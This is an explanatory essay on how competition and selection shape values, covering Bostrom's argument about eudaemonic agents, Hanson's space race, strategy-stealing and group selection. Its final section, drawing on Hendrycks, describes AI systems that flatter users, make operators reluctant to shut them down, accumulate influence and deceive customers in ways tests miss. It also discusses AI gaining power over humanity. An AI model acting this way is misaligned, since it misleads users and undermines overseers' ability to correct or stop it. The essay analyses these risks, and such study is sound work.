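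So the reply defends computerised trading well, but is less convincing about the race to be first. An exchange could collect orders over a short interval and fill them all together at a single price, which would make a lead of a few microseconds almost worthless. Fast firms could still post offers. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that this would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%, or by 7% to 42% under other definitions of a race. Their figures come from a model, not from an exchange that made the change, and one of them, Budish, had earlier helped propose such auctions.

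### When rivalry favours producers

Secure property makes taking less profitable. If A and B could each keep what they produced, A would have 200 and B would have 100, instead of 75 each. But the law can also protect extraction, as it did when courts upheld a mill owner's monopoly. The English Parliament restricted royal grants of monopoly in 1624, and Baumol thinks this may have led some people to improve farms and industry instead of seeking privileges.

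For competition to benefit customers, they also have to know what they are buying. Suppose a baker can save 20 cents a loaf by mixing chalk into the flour. If customers can taste it, they buy from another baker. If they can't, the dishonest baker can charge 20 cents less, and an honest competitor must use chalk too or lose customers. Competition then lowers the quality of the bread along with its price.

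Finally, producers have to pay for the harm they do, as the factory owners at the lake would under Pigou's tax. Otherwise a firm that pollutes can undersell a cleaner one. Charging traders in the same way would be hard because the races are worth £2 and end in microseconds, so it is simpler for the exchange to stop rewarding the fastest trader.

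## The argument that competition eliminates what people value

Parliament could restrict monopolies, and an exchange can stop rewarding its fastest traders, if enough people want the change. But competition can drive out the people who want it, as it might drive out grocers who care about closing on Sundays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could in this way eliminate everything that makes life worth living, even while technology and the economy keep advancing.

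### How a small difference in growth adds up

Suppose two kinds of people start with equal wealth. One kind reinvests nearly everything, and its wealth grows at a continuous rate of 3% a year. The other spends more on music, holidays and time with friends, and its wealth grows at 2%. After *t* years, the slower kind's share of the total is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*t*/100))

where *e* is about 2.718.

| Years | Slower kind's wealth (start = 1) | Faster kind's wealth (start = 1) | Slower kind's share |
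|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 20 | 27% |
| 200 | 55 | 403 | 12% |
| 500 | 22,000 | 3.3 million | 0.7% |

The share depends only on the gap between the growth rates, so rates of 7% and 6% would give the same percentages. A head start for the slower kind only delays the result. If the faster kind began with 1% of all wealth, it would have half after about 460 years.

Even the slower kind is 22,000 times richer than at the start. Bostrom therefore separates two meanings of "outcompeted" for what he calls eudaemonic agents, beings that keep consciousness and the activities that make life worth living. In the first, they could lose their resources to faster-growing competitors and die out. In the second, they could live on indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

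He thinks even a shrinking share would be a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have used better. This matters most when resources are limited. If wealth could multiply forever, less than 1% of it would still pay for a growing number of concerts. But if energy and land are fixed, growth has to stop, and a group with 0.7% of them has lost nearly all it might have had. Strict property rights could soften the loss by letting eudaemonic agents keep what they already own, but the faster growers would still reach most unclaimed resources first.

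### What the argument assumes

Bostrom doesn't number his premises, but his argument needs five.

1. Agents differ in their values. Some care about friendship, art or conscious enjoyment, and others would give these up to grow faster.
2. Agents pass their values on to their children, copies or successors.
3. Worthwhile experiences and activities have a competitive cost, so agents who give them up grow faster.
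4. Nobody controls the competition from outside and makes up for that cost.
5. The competition lasts long enough for differences in growth to add up.

If all five hold, the eudaemonic share falls towards zero. This is a selection effect, but not necessarily a multipolar trap. Alexander's clothing manufacturers would all have liked to pay their workers more, whereas the fastest growers here may not value music or friendship, or regret their loss.

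Bostrom argues that the minds, language and science evolution has already produced are not a good reason to trust it to continue, because we would see a successful past even if success were very rare. If life died out early on 99.9% of planets, everyone able to think about the question would still live on the remaining 0.1%.

Competition has also spread a way of life that few people would have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farming displaced hunting and gathering. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. This case shows that competition can lower people's welfare, but not that it eliminates everything they value, because the farmers still had music,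 families and friends.

### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

Bostrom's first scenario starts with uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. If engineers also learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules, an upload who needs to do accounts can rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Later, the same upload hires a language module to express thoughts and an executive module to make personal decisions. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, so they lose ground to those who outsource.

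Competition might eventually produce a rich and complicated economy in which nobody is conscious, so nobody would benefit from it. Bostrom compares the members of this economy to corporations, which most people value only for what they do for human beings. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

This scenario assumes that consciousness puts competitors at a disadvantage, which is uncertain. Bostrom accepts that the most efficient combination of modules may resemble a human mind, because a mathematics module might work well only with the language module that developed alongside it. Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, suggests that any intelligent agent able to model itself might be conscious. If so, competitors would gain nothing by getting rid of consciousness, and the third premise would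 not hold for consciousness. Carlsmith is less hopeful that beauty or kindness to the weak would survive in the same way.

In the second scenario, everyone stays conscious but does nothing except intense, repetitive work to improve some measure of output by a tiny fraction. Humour, sport, love and parenting came from tendencies that helped our ancestors reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that those tendencies will keep helping.

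Selection might bring this about quickly if employers could choose whom to copy. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of uploads, the economist Robin Hanson reasons from how humans usually behave. Bryan Caplan objected in a review for Econlib (2016) that the copies would mostly come from the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. Caplan was criticizing Hanson's forecasts, but his point also makes Bostrom's fifth premise less necessary, because a few rounds of hiring could do what would otherwise take many generations.

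### Why present abundance may not last

People in rich countries have far more leisure and comfort than they need to survive, which seems to contradict the argument. Bostrom replies that we live in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires are no longer the ones that would leave the most descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but very few men do. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, but contraception lets them have sex without having children.

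If current conditions continued, selection would favour people who want large families or dislike contraception. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control and averages nine children per woman. For now, both such changes and human reproduction are slow. The economy has grown faster than the population for two centuries, so average incomes have risen.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. She agrees to be copied if the copy will earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy can borrow money for its own hardware and start work at once, because it doesn't have to grow up and already knows contract law. As long as wages stay above that minimum, she has no reason to refuse another copy.

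Even if most uploads refuse to copy themselves, a few willing ones will keep doing so until wages fall to about the lowest that any of them will accept. Other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those who remain are copies of one person. Hanson later said in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?* that a wage must cover the rent of the hardware, each copy's share of the training costs, and whatever extra it takes to get two capable uploads to compete for the job. If hardware rents for $2,000 a year and ten thousand copies split a training bill of $1 million, a first-year wage a little above $2,100 would be enough.

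The economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep pushing wages back down. According to Econlib, this model has failed for biological humans for centuries but would fit minds that can be copied like software. If the number of copies doubled every month, there would be 4,096 times as many after a year. Even if the economy doubled in that year, average income would fall to 1/2,048 of what it was. A government that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Settling other planets wouldn't solve this either, because even expansion at the speed of light can't keep up with a population that keeps doubling.

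This prediction depends on the fourth premise, since a law against unlimited copying would keep wages up. Low wages also wouldn't necessarily make life worthless. Hanson expected most uploads to value their lives, even hard or short ones, and he expected total wealth to rise. He recommended accepting uploads or, at worst, taxing them, rather than trying to delay or segregate them.

Assadi argues that the present may also be unusual because technology changes so fast that a set of institutions rarely has time to spread everywhere before conditions change again. If technological progress eventually slows, selection will have more time to favour whatever works best under settled conditions.

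### Whether display would protect art and play

People danced and told jokes long before they were rich, so abundance alone can't explain why they do it. One explanation is that these activities advertise qualities that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail, and good jokes may likewise require a quick mind. If this advertising makes up for the time and energy spent on play, then play is not a net competitive disadvantage, and the third premise fails.

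Bostrom can't rule this out but doubts that it will save what matters. Much display in nature attracts mates, and minds that reproduce by copying don't need mates. There may also be more efficient ways to prove one's qualities. Bank lenders already prefer account statements to expensive watches as proof of wealth, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Displays can also be worthless or harmful. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and gang members may fight to look tough.

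### Preventing harmful variants or changing what succeeds

One remedy would be to prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising, which would remove the argument's premise that values differ. Error-correcting codes could make copies of an upload almost perfectly accurate, but agents' values could still change as they learned, grew, met new ideas and combined modules in new ways. Preventing all such changes would require a society in which nobody could experiment. Some people alive today would also happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He thinks prevention can help only in particular cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems hostile to human values.

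The other remedy is to change which agents succeed. A government could ban outsourcing, but that would lose its benefits. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic ways of living. In the example of the two kinds of people who began with equal wealth, a yearly tax of half a percent on the wealth of the faster-growing kind, paid to the slower-growing kind, would make the wealth of both grow at 2.5%, so each would keep half of the total.

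Agents that lack consciousness or a sense of fun are a threat only if they reduce the resources available to eudaemonic agents, so the aim isn't to eliminate all of them. Unconscious robots could be very useful, just as other species are useful to humans. Even robots that owned property might leave eudaemonic agents better off if they added enough to total resources.

People who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them without a subsidy, but Bostrom gives several reasons why this might not be enough. More productive agents could steal from the others or influence governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents or their descendants might come to want other things. And because people can benefit from the survival of eudaemonic life without paying for it, each may leave the cost to others, as the fish farmers did when they switched off their filters.

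### From local control to a singleton

Suppose one country introduces the half-percent tax and an identical neighbour does not. After 500 years, the country with the tax is 268,000 times richer than at the start, and its neighbour is 1.65 million times richer. The taxing country then holds 14% of their combined wealth, and about 1% after 1,000 years. The tax has stopped selection among that country's citizens, but selection continues between the two countries.

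Bostrom concludes that local control would fail in the long run. It may fail sooner, because a government that expects to fall behind may drop its policy before that happens. The prospect of selection would then be acting as an incentive. Minimum wage laws for uploads raise the same problem. Hanson accepted in his interview with Gizmodo that such laws could raise pay, but an employer might run the same minds somewhere else.

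After 500 years, the tax still leaves the people it protects about twelve times richer than they would have been without it. If their neighbour leaves them alone, they have failed only in the sense that their share of the world has shrunk.

Bostrom's solution is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, adds that this power must be able to prevent threats to its own existence and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could protect eudaemonic life without being outcompeted. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a moral code so widely accepted and enforced that nobody gains by breaking it.

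A singleton might also arise from a war between eudaemonic agents and their rivals. Each kind might ally with members of the other rather than form two opposing camps. If agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents could bargain for protection in the winning one. That alliance would be a singleton, but Bostrom would prefer to create one without the destruction of a war.

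He says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that the bad outcomes are the default, and argues only that a singleton would be necessary if they were. Whether to work towards one now is a separate question, because an oppressive singleton could become global and permanent. A badly governed country today may lose people to emigration, fall behind its rivals or copy a better system from abroad. Under a bad singleton there would be nowhere else to go and no better example to copy, and surveillance might prevent rebellion forever.

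Assadi questions whether a world government is the only solution. Independent states might coordinate well enough to ban harmful forms of competition. They could deposit money that they would lose if they broke an agreement, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But such machines could be hard to trust. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could make an object containing very little nuclear material register as a warhead.

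Coordination strong enough to work might count as a singleton on Bostrom's broad definition, which includes alliances. Assadi's other alternative, defence being much easier than attack, is a clearer exception because a group could then ignore its competitors and still keep its territory. Hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them by ship. Distances in space might someday give similar protection, although a group would have to survive until then.

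Assadi combines these possibilities in a lower bound. If nothing else could prevent an unchosen, competition-driven future, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

If each of the three safeguards has a 70% chance of appearing when the earlier ones have not, the chance that none appears is 0.3³, or 2.7%. This assumes that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose power to AI systems, and it doesn't measure how bad an unchosen future would be.

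### A race to the stars

Bostrom's worry about unclaimed resources draws on Hanson's (1998) model of space settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists travel between "oases", such as stars, and use what they find to build more ships. Colonies have different values and choose their own strategies. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. Over time, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose strategies sustain the highest average speed.

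Suppose ships fly at half the speed of light to stars ten light-years away, and one ship in a thousand survives the trip. A new colony has enough resources for one ship, and its resources double every year. After ten years it can launch 1,024 ships, of which about one arrives. Each step takes 30 years, including 20 years of flight, so the frontier advances at a third of the speed of light.

A colony that leaves after nine years can launch only 512 ships. On average, half a ship survives, so its line soon dies out. A colony that stays for twenty years, whether to enjoy its home or to build a thousand times as many ships, advances at a quarter of the speed of light. After 1,200 years, the slower line is 300 light-years from home and the faster line is 400, so the faster line holds the frontier even though the slower colonies had more time to enjoy their homes or build ships.

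This illustrates Hanson's general result that, at a stable frontier, on average only one ship from each colony survives to found another. If more survived, some colonists could leave slightly earlier without their numbers falling. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Frontier colonists would take whatever supports rapid growth and move on. He suggests they might leave most of a star's light and mass unused, because collecting them would take too long. Slower settlers with other values could then use what remained. Hanson says he has given little attention to these later waves, so his model is a better guide to what would control the frontier than to how much of value would be left behind it.

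The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. Crossing our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, would take ten thousand of these ten-light-year steps, giving selection plenty of time to work. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model with one in which settlers travel much farther at a time and need few generations and limited resources, so competition may not last long enough for selection to have the predicted effect. But this plan isn't designed for maximum speed, and rivalry among the settlers might push them to change it.

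Carlsmith suggests that every side in Hanson's race might prefer to go slower, so an agreement could help them all. A colonist who wants only to expand would have no reason to sign one. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also expects the result to depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The idea of strategy-stealing challenges the premise that worthwhile activities put colonists at a disadvantage, since patient colonists might copy the fastest strategy and enjoy its rewards later.

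Hanson is also less troubled than Bostrom by continued selection. In *Earth: A Status Report*, he accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values where necessary, and says he is grateful to be a living, intelligent creature. Bostrom warns against treating success as proof of worth, since a plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than its victims without being better. Hanson's acceptance doesn't depend on that mistake, because someone can welcome descendants with unfamiliar values without thinking that whatever wins is good. But welcoming the mindless outsourcers is much harder, because they would have no experiences and so could not feel the gratitude he describes.

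## Whether good values are a competitive handicap

Bostrom's argument depends on the premise that worthwhile experiences and activities are a competitive disadvantage. Kindness may not be one, though it can look like one by definition because money given to a stranger can't also be reinvested. A kind agent might compete exactly as a ruthless one would and use its winnings to help others. Even if kindness puts each person at a disadvantage, groups of kind people may grow faster than groups of selfish ones.

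### Copying the best strategy

Game theorists use the term "strategy-stealing" for a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses has no method that always wins. If the second player had one, the first player could put a cross anywhere and then follow that method as if playing second. An extra cross never does any harm, so both players would win, which is impossible.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applies the idea to competition between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He assumes that whatever such a system could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could do something analogous and gain about as much. He means flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which its holder can later use for any purpose.

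A simple case shows why copying might work. Suppose a hundred groups each hold 1% of all influence and have the same options, and whatever one group gains, others lose. Ninety-nine are kind and one is ruthless. Nash proved that a contest like this has an equilibrium in which all the groups use the same strategy, perhaps choosing some moves at random, and each can expect to end up with 1%. If the kind groups use that strategy, the ruthless group can't expect more than 1%, because in an equilibrium nobody gains by switching alone. The kind groups can therefore expect to keep at least 99% between them.

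A minority has no such guarantee. If only one group in a hundred is kind, the other ninety-nine can combine against it, and copying any one of them won't help.

Christiano offered the idea as an assumption for use in other arguments, and did not claim that it always holds. Wei Dai replied that it is really a goal, because people would have to work to make it true. Dai also pointed out that people could keep their share of influence and still not get a good future, since they might use that influence badly.

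### Patient altruists

Differences in growth rates, which counted against eudaemonic agents, can also favour altruists. Suppose two heirs each invest $1 million at a continuous return of 5% a year. One spends 2% of her wealth on herself every year. The other wants to help people and doesn't mind whether they live now or in a century, so he reinvests everything. After a hundred years she has $20 million and he has $148 million, or 88% of their combined wealth.

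The advantage here comes from patience, so a miser who never gives anything away would do just as well as a patient altruist. An altruist who spends money now because they can't bear to let people go hungry will fall behind.

Christiano accepted that people who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it. He thought this might give AI systems that care more about the distant future a one-time advantage, without changing the basic situation. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value, if people would later wish they had cared more about the long term.

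Good values could be a very small handicap in a race to settle space if the civilisation that holds them is patient. A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can expand almost as fast as a rival that only wants to expand. It would first settle the most distant galaxies it can reach, and only then start using its resources for happy lives. In Hanson's model, its colonists would leave after ten years like everyone else, and would live well only in the systems behind the frontier.

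The kind civilisation's ships carry only one extra thing, a set of instructions about what to do at the end. If this slows them by one part in a trillion, they fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years, which matters less than a chance collision or a longer gap between two stars. Because space is expanding, most distant galaxies are already out of reach, so the race ends long before such a small difference can add up, as it eventually would in an endless universe.

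The instructions also have to stay intact during the journey. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would make it possible to preserve detailed statements of values far into the future without losing any information. Bostrom, though, worried that values would change as agents learned. Forethought's answer, in effect, is that institutions run by such AI could pursue the original values faithfully, given enough investment. That investment is a competitive disadvantage, because a rival that doesn't care what its descendants value can avoid it.

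Copying rivals is also useless if winning uses up whatever the winner wanted. If kind settlers must burn a tenth of each star system to keep pace with their rivals, they can still use the rest, but if they must burn all of it, they have nothing left to enjoy. The waste should fall towards the end, though. An early gain in speed leads to many more colonies, but once settlers have nowhere left to go, they have no reason to burn the last systems they reach.

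### Where copying fails

Christiano lists several reasons people might be unable to copy a competitor's success. Some goals are harder to delegate than others. An investor can see from the accounts whether a fund manager has made money. A charity that wants children to have happier lives can't check its results as easily, so its manager may spend the budget on whatever looks best in the annual report. The same problem arises when delegating to an AI system or a government department. Large groups may also find it easier to unite around a simple goal than a complicated one.

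Extra checking costs money, so the charity will grow more slowly than a rival with a simpler goal. It could avoid some of this cost by telling its manager only to make money for now. Someone would still have to judge the spending later, but by then the competition might be over.

Threats are a separate difficulty because they can exploit what one side cares about. Suppose two neighbours share a forest that one loves and the other considers worthless. The neighbour who considers it worthless can demand money for not burning it down. The one who loves it can't make the same threat, since burning the forest would hurt only himself. He might do better by becoming known for never paying, but if the threat is real he may lose the forest.

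A reckless group can also gain at everyone's expense without threatening anyone. Suppose a group with 1% of all influence can run an experiment that has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise doubles the group's share. Its expected share rises to 1.8%, so a group that cares only about its influence will go ahead. Everyone else's expected share falls from 99% to 88.2%, and copying the experiment would only add to the risk of destruction. The proof with a hundred groups doesn't cover this case because total influence is no longer fixed.

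Persuasion can change what people want, so a group can keep all its resources and still lose control of how they are used. People could protect themselves by refusing to listen to clever arguments, but they would also miss useful information. Some values may be easier to argue for than others, and the most persuasive values may not be the best ones. Kindness is not necessarily at a disadvantage, since many people find it attractive.

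Competitors may also start with unequal skills. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that people can't copy a strategy that a rival hides or that is beyond their ability. It also notes that humanity currently has all the power and would have to give some up by mistake before AI systems could take the rest. People may find it hard to avoid such mistakes when their rivals understand more than they do.

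People could have an AI system do the copying for them, but Dai argued that a system that respects its owner's wishes will also respect the owner's mistakes, so it will do worse than one that simply pursues a goal as well as it can. Christiano replied that he had broad wishes in mind, such as gaining influence that the owner can control and use later. Dai suspected him of relying on narrow wishes when arguing that the system would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that he usually meant what the owner would want after reflection. He conceded that he might have mixed up the two senses somewhere but doubted that this hid an important problem.

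Finally, people need food, air and safety from attack now, and most want to see their children grow up. An AI system that cares only about the distant future has an advantage over them because it can postpone everything except competing. This handicap affects selfish people at least as much as kind ones, since selfish people can only benefit while they are alive, whereas an altruist may be content to help people who haven't been born yet.

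Strategy-stealing therefore helps people most when they care about results and can wait for them. It helps less when their values limit how they may pursue those results, because someone who refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying, however good the cause.

### When cooperators lose everywhere and still gain

Selection can favour helping others if it acts on groups, even among bacteria and hens, which can't plan to be kind later. Suppose two villages each have 100 people. Cooperators maintain the irrigation ditches, which gives everyone in their village more food. Free riders use the water without doing the work, so they can raise more children.

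| | Village A | Village B | Both villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Cooperators at the start | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
| People a generation later | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Cooperators a generation later | 225 (75%) | 15 (15%) | 240 (60%) |

Cooperators' share of the population falls by five percentage points in each village but rises by ten overall, because the village with more cooperators has grown faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

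An equation published by George Price in 1970 separates the two effects. For groups of equal starting size, it can be written as

*W* · Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + Mean(*w* · Δ*p*)

Here *w* is the number of times a group multiplies, *p* is its starting share of cooperators, and Δ*p* is the change in that share. *W* is the average of *w* across the groups, and Δ*P* is the change in the cooperators' share of the whole population.

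- Cov(*w*, *p*), the covariance, measures how far groups with more cooperators grow faster. It equals the average of *w* · *p* minus the average of *w* times the average of *p*. In the villages, this is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/2 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.3.
- Mean(*w* · Δ*p*) measures what happens inside the groups and gives more weight to those that grow more. In the villages, it is (3 × −0.05 + 1 × −0.05)/2, or −0.1.

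The sum is 0.2, and dividing it by the average growth of 2 gives a rise of 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Selection between the villages has outweighed selection within them. As in the sorting that Skyrms described, cooperators do well only because most of them live with other cooperators.

The gain doesn't last by itself. If the villages stay separate, the cooperators' share keeps falling in both and must eventually fall overall. If people move between villages until each has 60% cooperators, the covariance is zero and only the loss within the villages remains. Cooperation keeps spreading only if new groups form repeatedly and differ from one another.

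### Bacteria that share a resource

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced this effect with two engineered strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain, the producers, makes a small molecule that switches on resistance to an antibiotic in any cell it reaches, whichever strain the cell belongs to. The other strain benefits from the molecule without making it. The producers multiply more slowly, and they carry a fluorescent protein so that researchers can count them.

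The researchers prepared twelve cultures with shares of producers from 0 to 100%, grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours, and repeated this 21 times. Non-producers grew faster than producers within the mixed cultures, but cultures that began with more producers grew larger, with a correlation of 0.988. The producers' share of the ten mixed cultures pooled together rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points in the 19 trials where the researchers measured it.

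The researchers had chosen those mixtures themselves, so they next tested whether chance could create enough variety. They diluted a population so that each of 288 small wells started with an average of only two or three cells. A well that starts with one producer and one non-producer is half producers, even if producers are rare in the whole population. After each round of growth, the researchers pooled all the wells and diluted them again. Producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95% in five rounds.

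The strains gave producers no private advantage, so that can't explain the result. But the result depended on the conditions. With many more founders per well, the wells would all have had nearly the same mixture. And if the cultures had kept growing to their limit, those with few producers would have caught up in size. The experiment shows that selection between groups can outweigh selection within them, but not that natural populations regularly form groups in the required way.

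### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeding gives a more practical example. Farmers can get more eggs by breeding from the hens that lay the most, but *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, and they peck and cannibalise the others. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* describes a commercial strain whose egg production rose significantly over more than 20 years of selection. Among hens with untrimmed beaks, deaths linked to aggression and related injuries rose about tenfold.

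In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) bred from whole cages instead. Starting in 1982 with White Leghorns, he housed hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each family as a group. The cages held nine birds each, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

| Result in the group-selected line | Early value | Later value |
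|---|---|---|
| Hens dying in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days of survival in a year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total weight of eggs | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Deaths fell between the second and sixth generations, with most of the drop coming by the third. By the sixth, the hens in shared cages were dying at about the same rate as unselected hens living alone (9.1%).

Those solitary hens show how little room for improvement remained, but not what breeding from the best individuals would have done. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) report in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* that individual selection from the same base population made survival worse and led to extensive feather pecking. In a second 1996 paper with the same title as the hen study, Craig and Muir compared the behaviour of the group-selected line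 with that of its unselected ancestors and a separate commercial strain. The group-selected hens may have differed from the commercial hens partly because they had different ancestry.

The hens in each of Muir's cages were also related, so the experiment can't separate the effect of living in groups from the effect of living with relatives. A hen that spares her half-sisters helps birds that may carry the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton expressed this as the rule *rb* > *c*, under which helping can spread if its benefit *b*, multiplied by the helper's relatedness *r* to the recipient, exceeds its cost *c*.

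Muir, Bijma and Schinckel tested how much relatedness matters by breeding quail for weight at 43 days. They kept sixteen birds to a cage and counted a bird that had died as weighing nothing. They selected individual birds rather than whole cages, but used the weights of each bird's relatives to estimate its genetic merit. In one line, all the birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other, no two cage-mates did. Over 17 overlapping rounds of selection, average weight rose by 1.30 grams a round in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

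In a cage of sixteen birds, a bird's small effects on each neighbour can add up to a large total. Muir and colleagues estimate that the variance in birds' genetic effects is 24.6 for their own weight and only 1.04 for the weight of each cage-mate. But each bird has fifteen cage-mates, so the variance in its total effect on them is 15² × 1.04, or 234. A breeder who looks only at each bird's own weight therefore misses most of its genes' effect on the weight of the whole cage.

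Relatedness helps group selection but isn't always necessary. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* cites experiments on flour beetles in which selecting randomly formed groups changed population size, but selecting individuals did not.

In all these experiments, researchers controlled how the groups formed, and in the hen experiment Muir also chose which groups would breed. In nature, groups often exchange members, and survivors of failed groups may join others. Muir and colleagues note that most biologists consider the conditions for the classic form of group selection too rare to explain much cooperation, though the debate continues. According to *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (2025), the relative strength of selection on individual and group social behaviour is largely unknown.

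### War and large societies

War can select among human groups, as the breeder selected among cages. In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), Peter Turchin and colleagues tested whether war helped produce large states. They hypothesized that institutions which hold many people together are a burden to maintain but help societies win wars, so they spread where fighting is intense. They simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500, with chariots and cavalry spreading over time and mountains making conquest harder. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where and when large societies arose, but only 16% when it left out the spread of military technology.

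The difference between 65% and 16% is good evidence that something connected with horse warfare mattered, but weaker evidence that war made people cooperative. Horses also carried traders and officials, who could have helped large states form in other ways. And the historical data measure the size of states, not how people treated each other inside them. A ruler can hold an empire together with tribute and slavery, which are forms of extraction.

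Even where war does favour generosity among fellow citizens, outsiders may suffer for it. The Price equation treats a group's growth the same way whether its members produce more food or take it from someone else. Suppose Village A grows to 150 people by seizing Village B's fields, and B shrinks to 50. If the cooperators' shares within the villages change as before, to 75% and 15%, their overall share again rises from 50% to 60%. But the two villages together still have only 200 people, since A gained as many as B lost.

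If the people of Village A were also kind to their neighbours and left the fields alone, both villages might stay at 100 people. The covariance would then be zero, and the cooperators' share would fall to 45%.

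## Competition among AI systems and among the institutions that use them

AI companies copy the systems that sell and retire the ones that don't. This may act as a kind of selection, which could favour systems that deceive people and seek power. Separately, firms that use AI might automate so much to keep up with each other that nobody controls them any more. Even if every system obeyed its owner, governments and markets might stop serving people once they no longer needed people's work. These three arguments do not depend on one another.

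### Selection among AI systems

The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, each generation resembles the one before, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three. Systems vary because companies, armies and private users want them for different jobs. Developers build new systems by changing old ones, or at least reuse the designs and data that worked. Customers adopt some systems far more widely than others.

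Web browsers went through a similar process within a few decades. People left Internet Explorer when it became slow and unreliable, and Microsoft now bases its browser on the technology behind its rival Chrome. Hendrycks thinks AI systems could evolve much faster, with many generations in a few minutes.

He expects selection to favour several harmful traits:

- People rate answers by what they already believe, so a system that flatters a user's mistakes may score higher than one that corrects them.
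- An operator will hesitate to switch off a system if the whole business has come to depend on it.
- A system with more money and influence can get more done for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it.

Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, meaning only that it helps a system spread at the expense of others. The system needn't intend this, just as a cuckoo doesn't need a plan to get other birds to raise its young. He also compares a system told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that is profitable, so it will usually earn its owner more.

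Human developers choose which systems to build and sell, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. Developers can test for bad traits and remove the systems that have them. Suppose firms use 1,000 sales assistants, and 100 of them win extra customers by deceiving them. In each round, firms make 1.5 times as many copies of each deceptive assistant as of each honest one. After ten rounds, 87% of the assistants are deceptive. But if developers find and remove half of the deceptive ones in every round, fewer than 1% are deceptive after ten rounds. In this example, the deceptive share shrinks as long as developers remove more than a third of the deceptive assistants in each round.

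Now suppose one of the original 100 assistants deceives customers in a way the test can't detect. After ten rounds, about 7% of all assistants are deceptive, and most of them are copies of that one. After twenty rounds, 79% are deceptive. Breeders can therefore control a trait only if they can measure it. Breeding hens for eggs alone also made them more aggressive, a problem Muir solved by selecting whole cages rather than individual hens.

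AI developers might find a similar solution, but they also compete with each other. A developer who withdraws a deceptive assistant may lose customers to one who keeps it. In reply to the idea that people can shape AI however they like, Hendrycks argues that competition will still influence which systems succeed. Competition would have much less influence if a single trustworthy developer dominated the market, but he thinks that is highly improbable.

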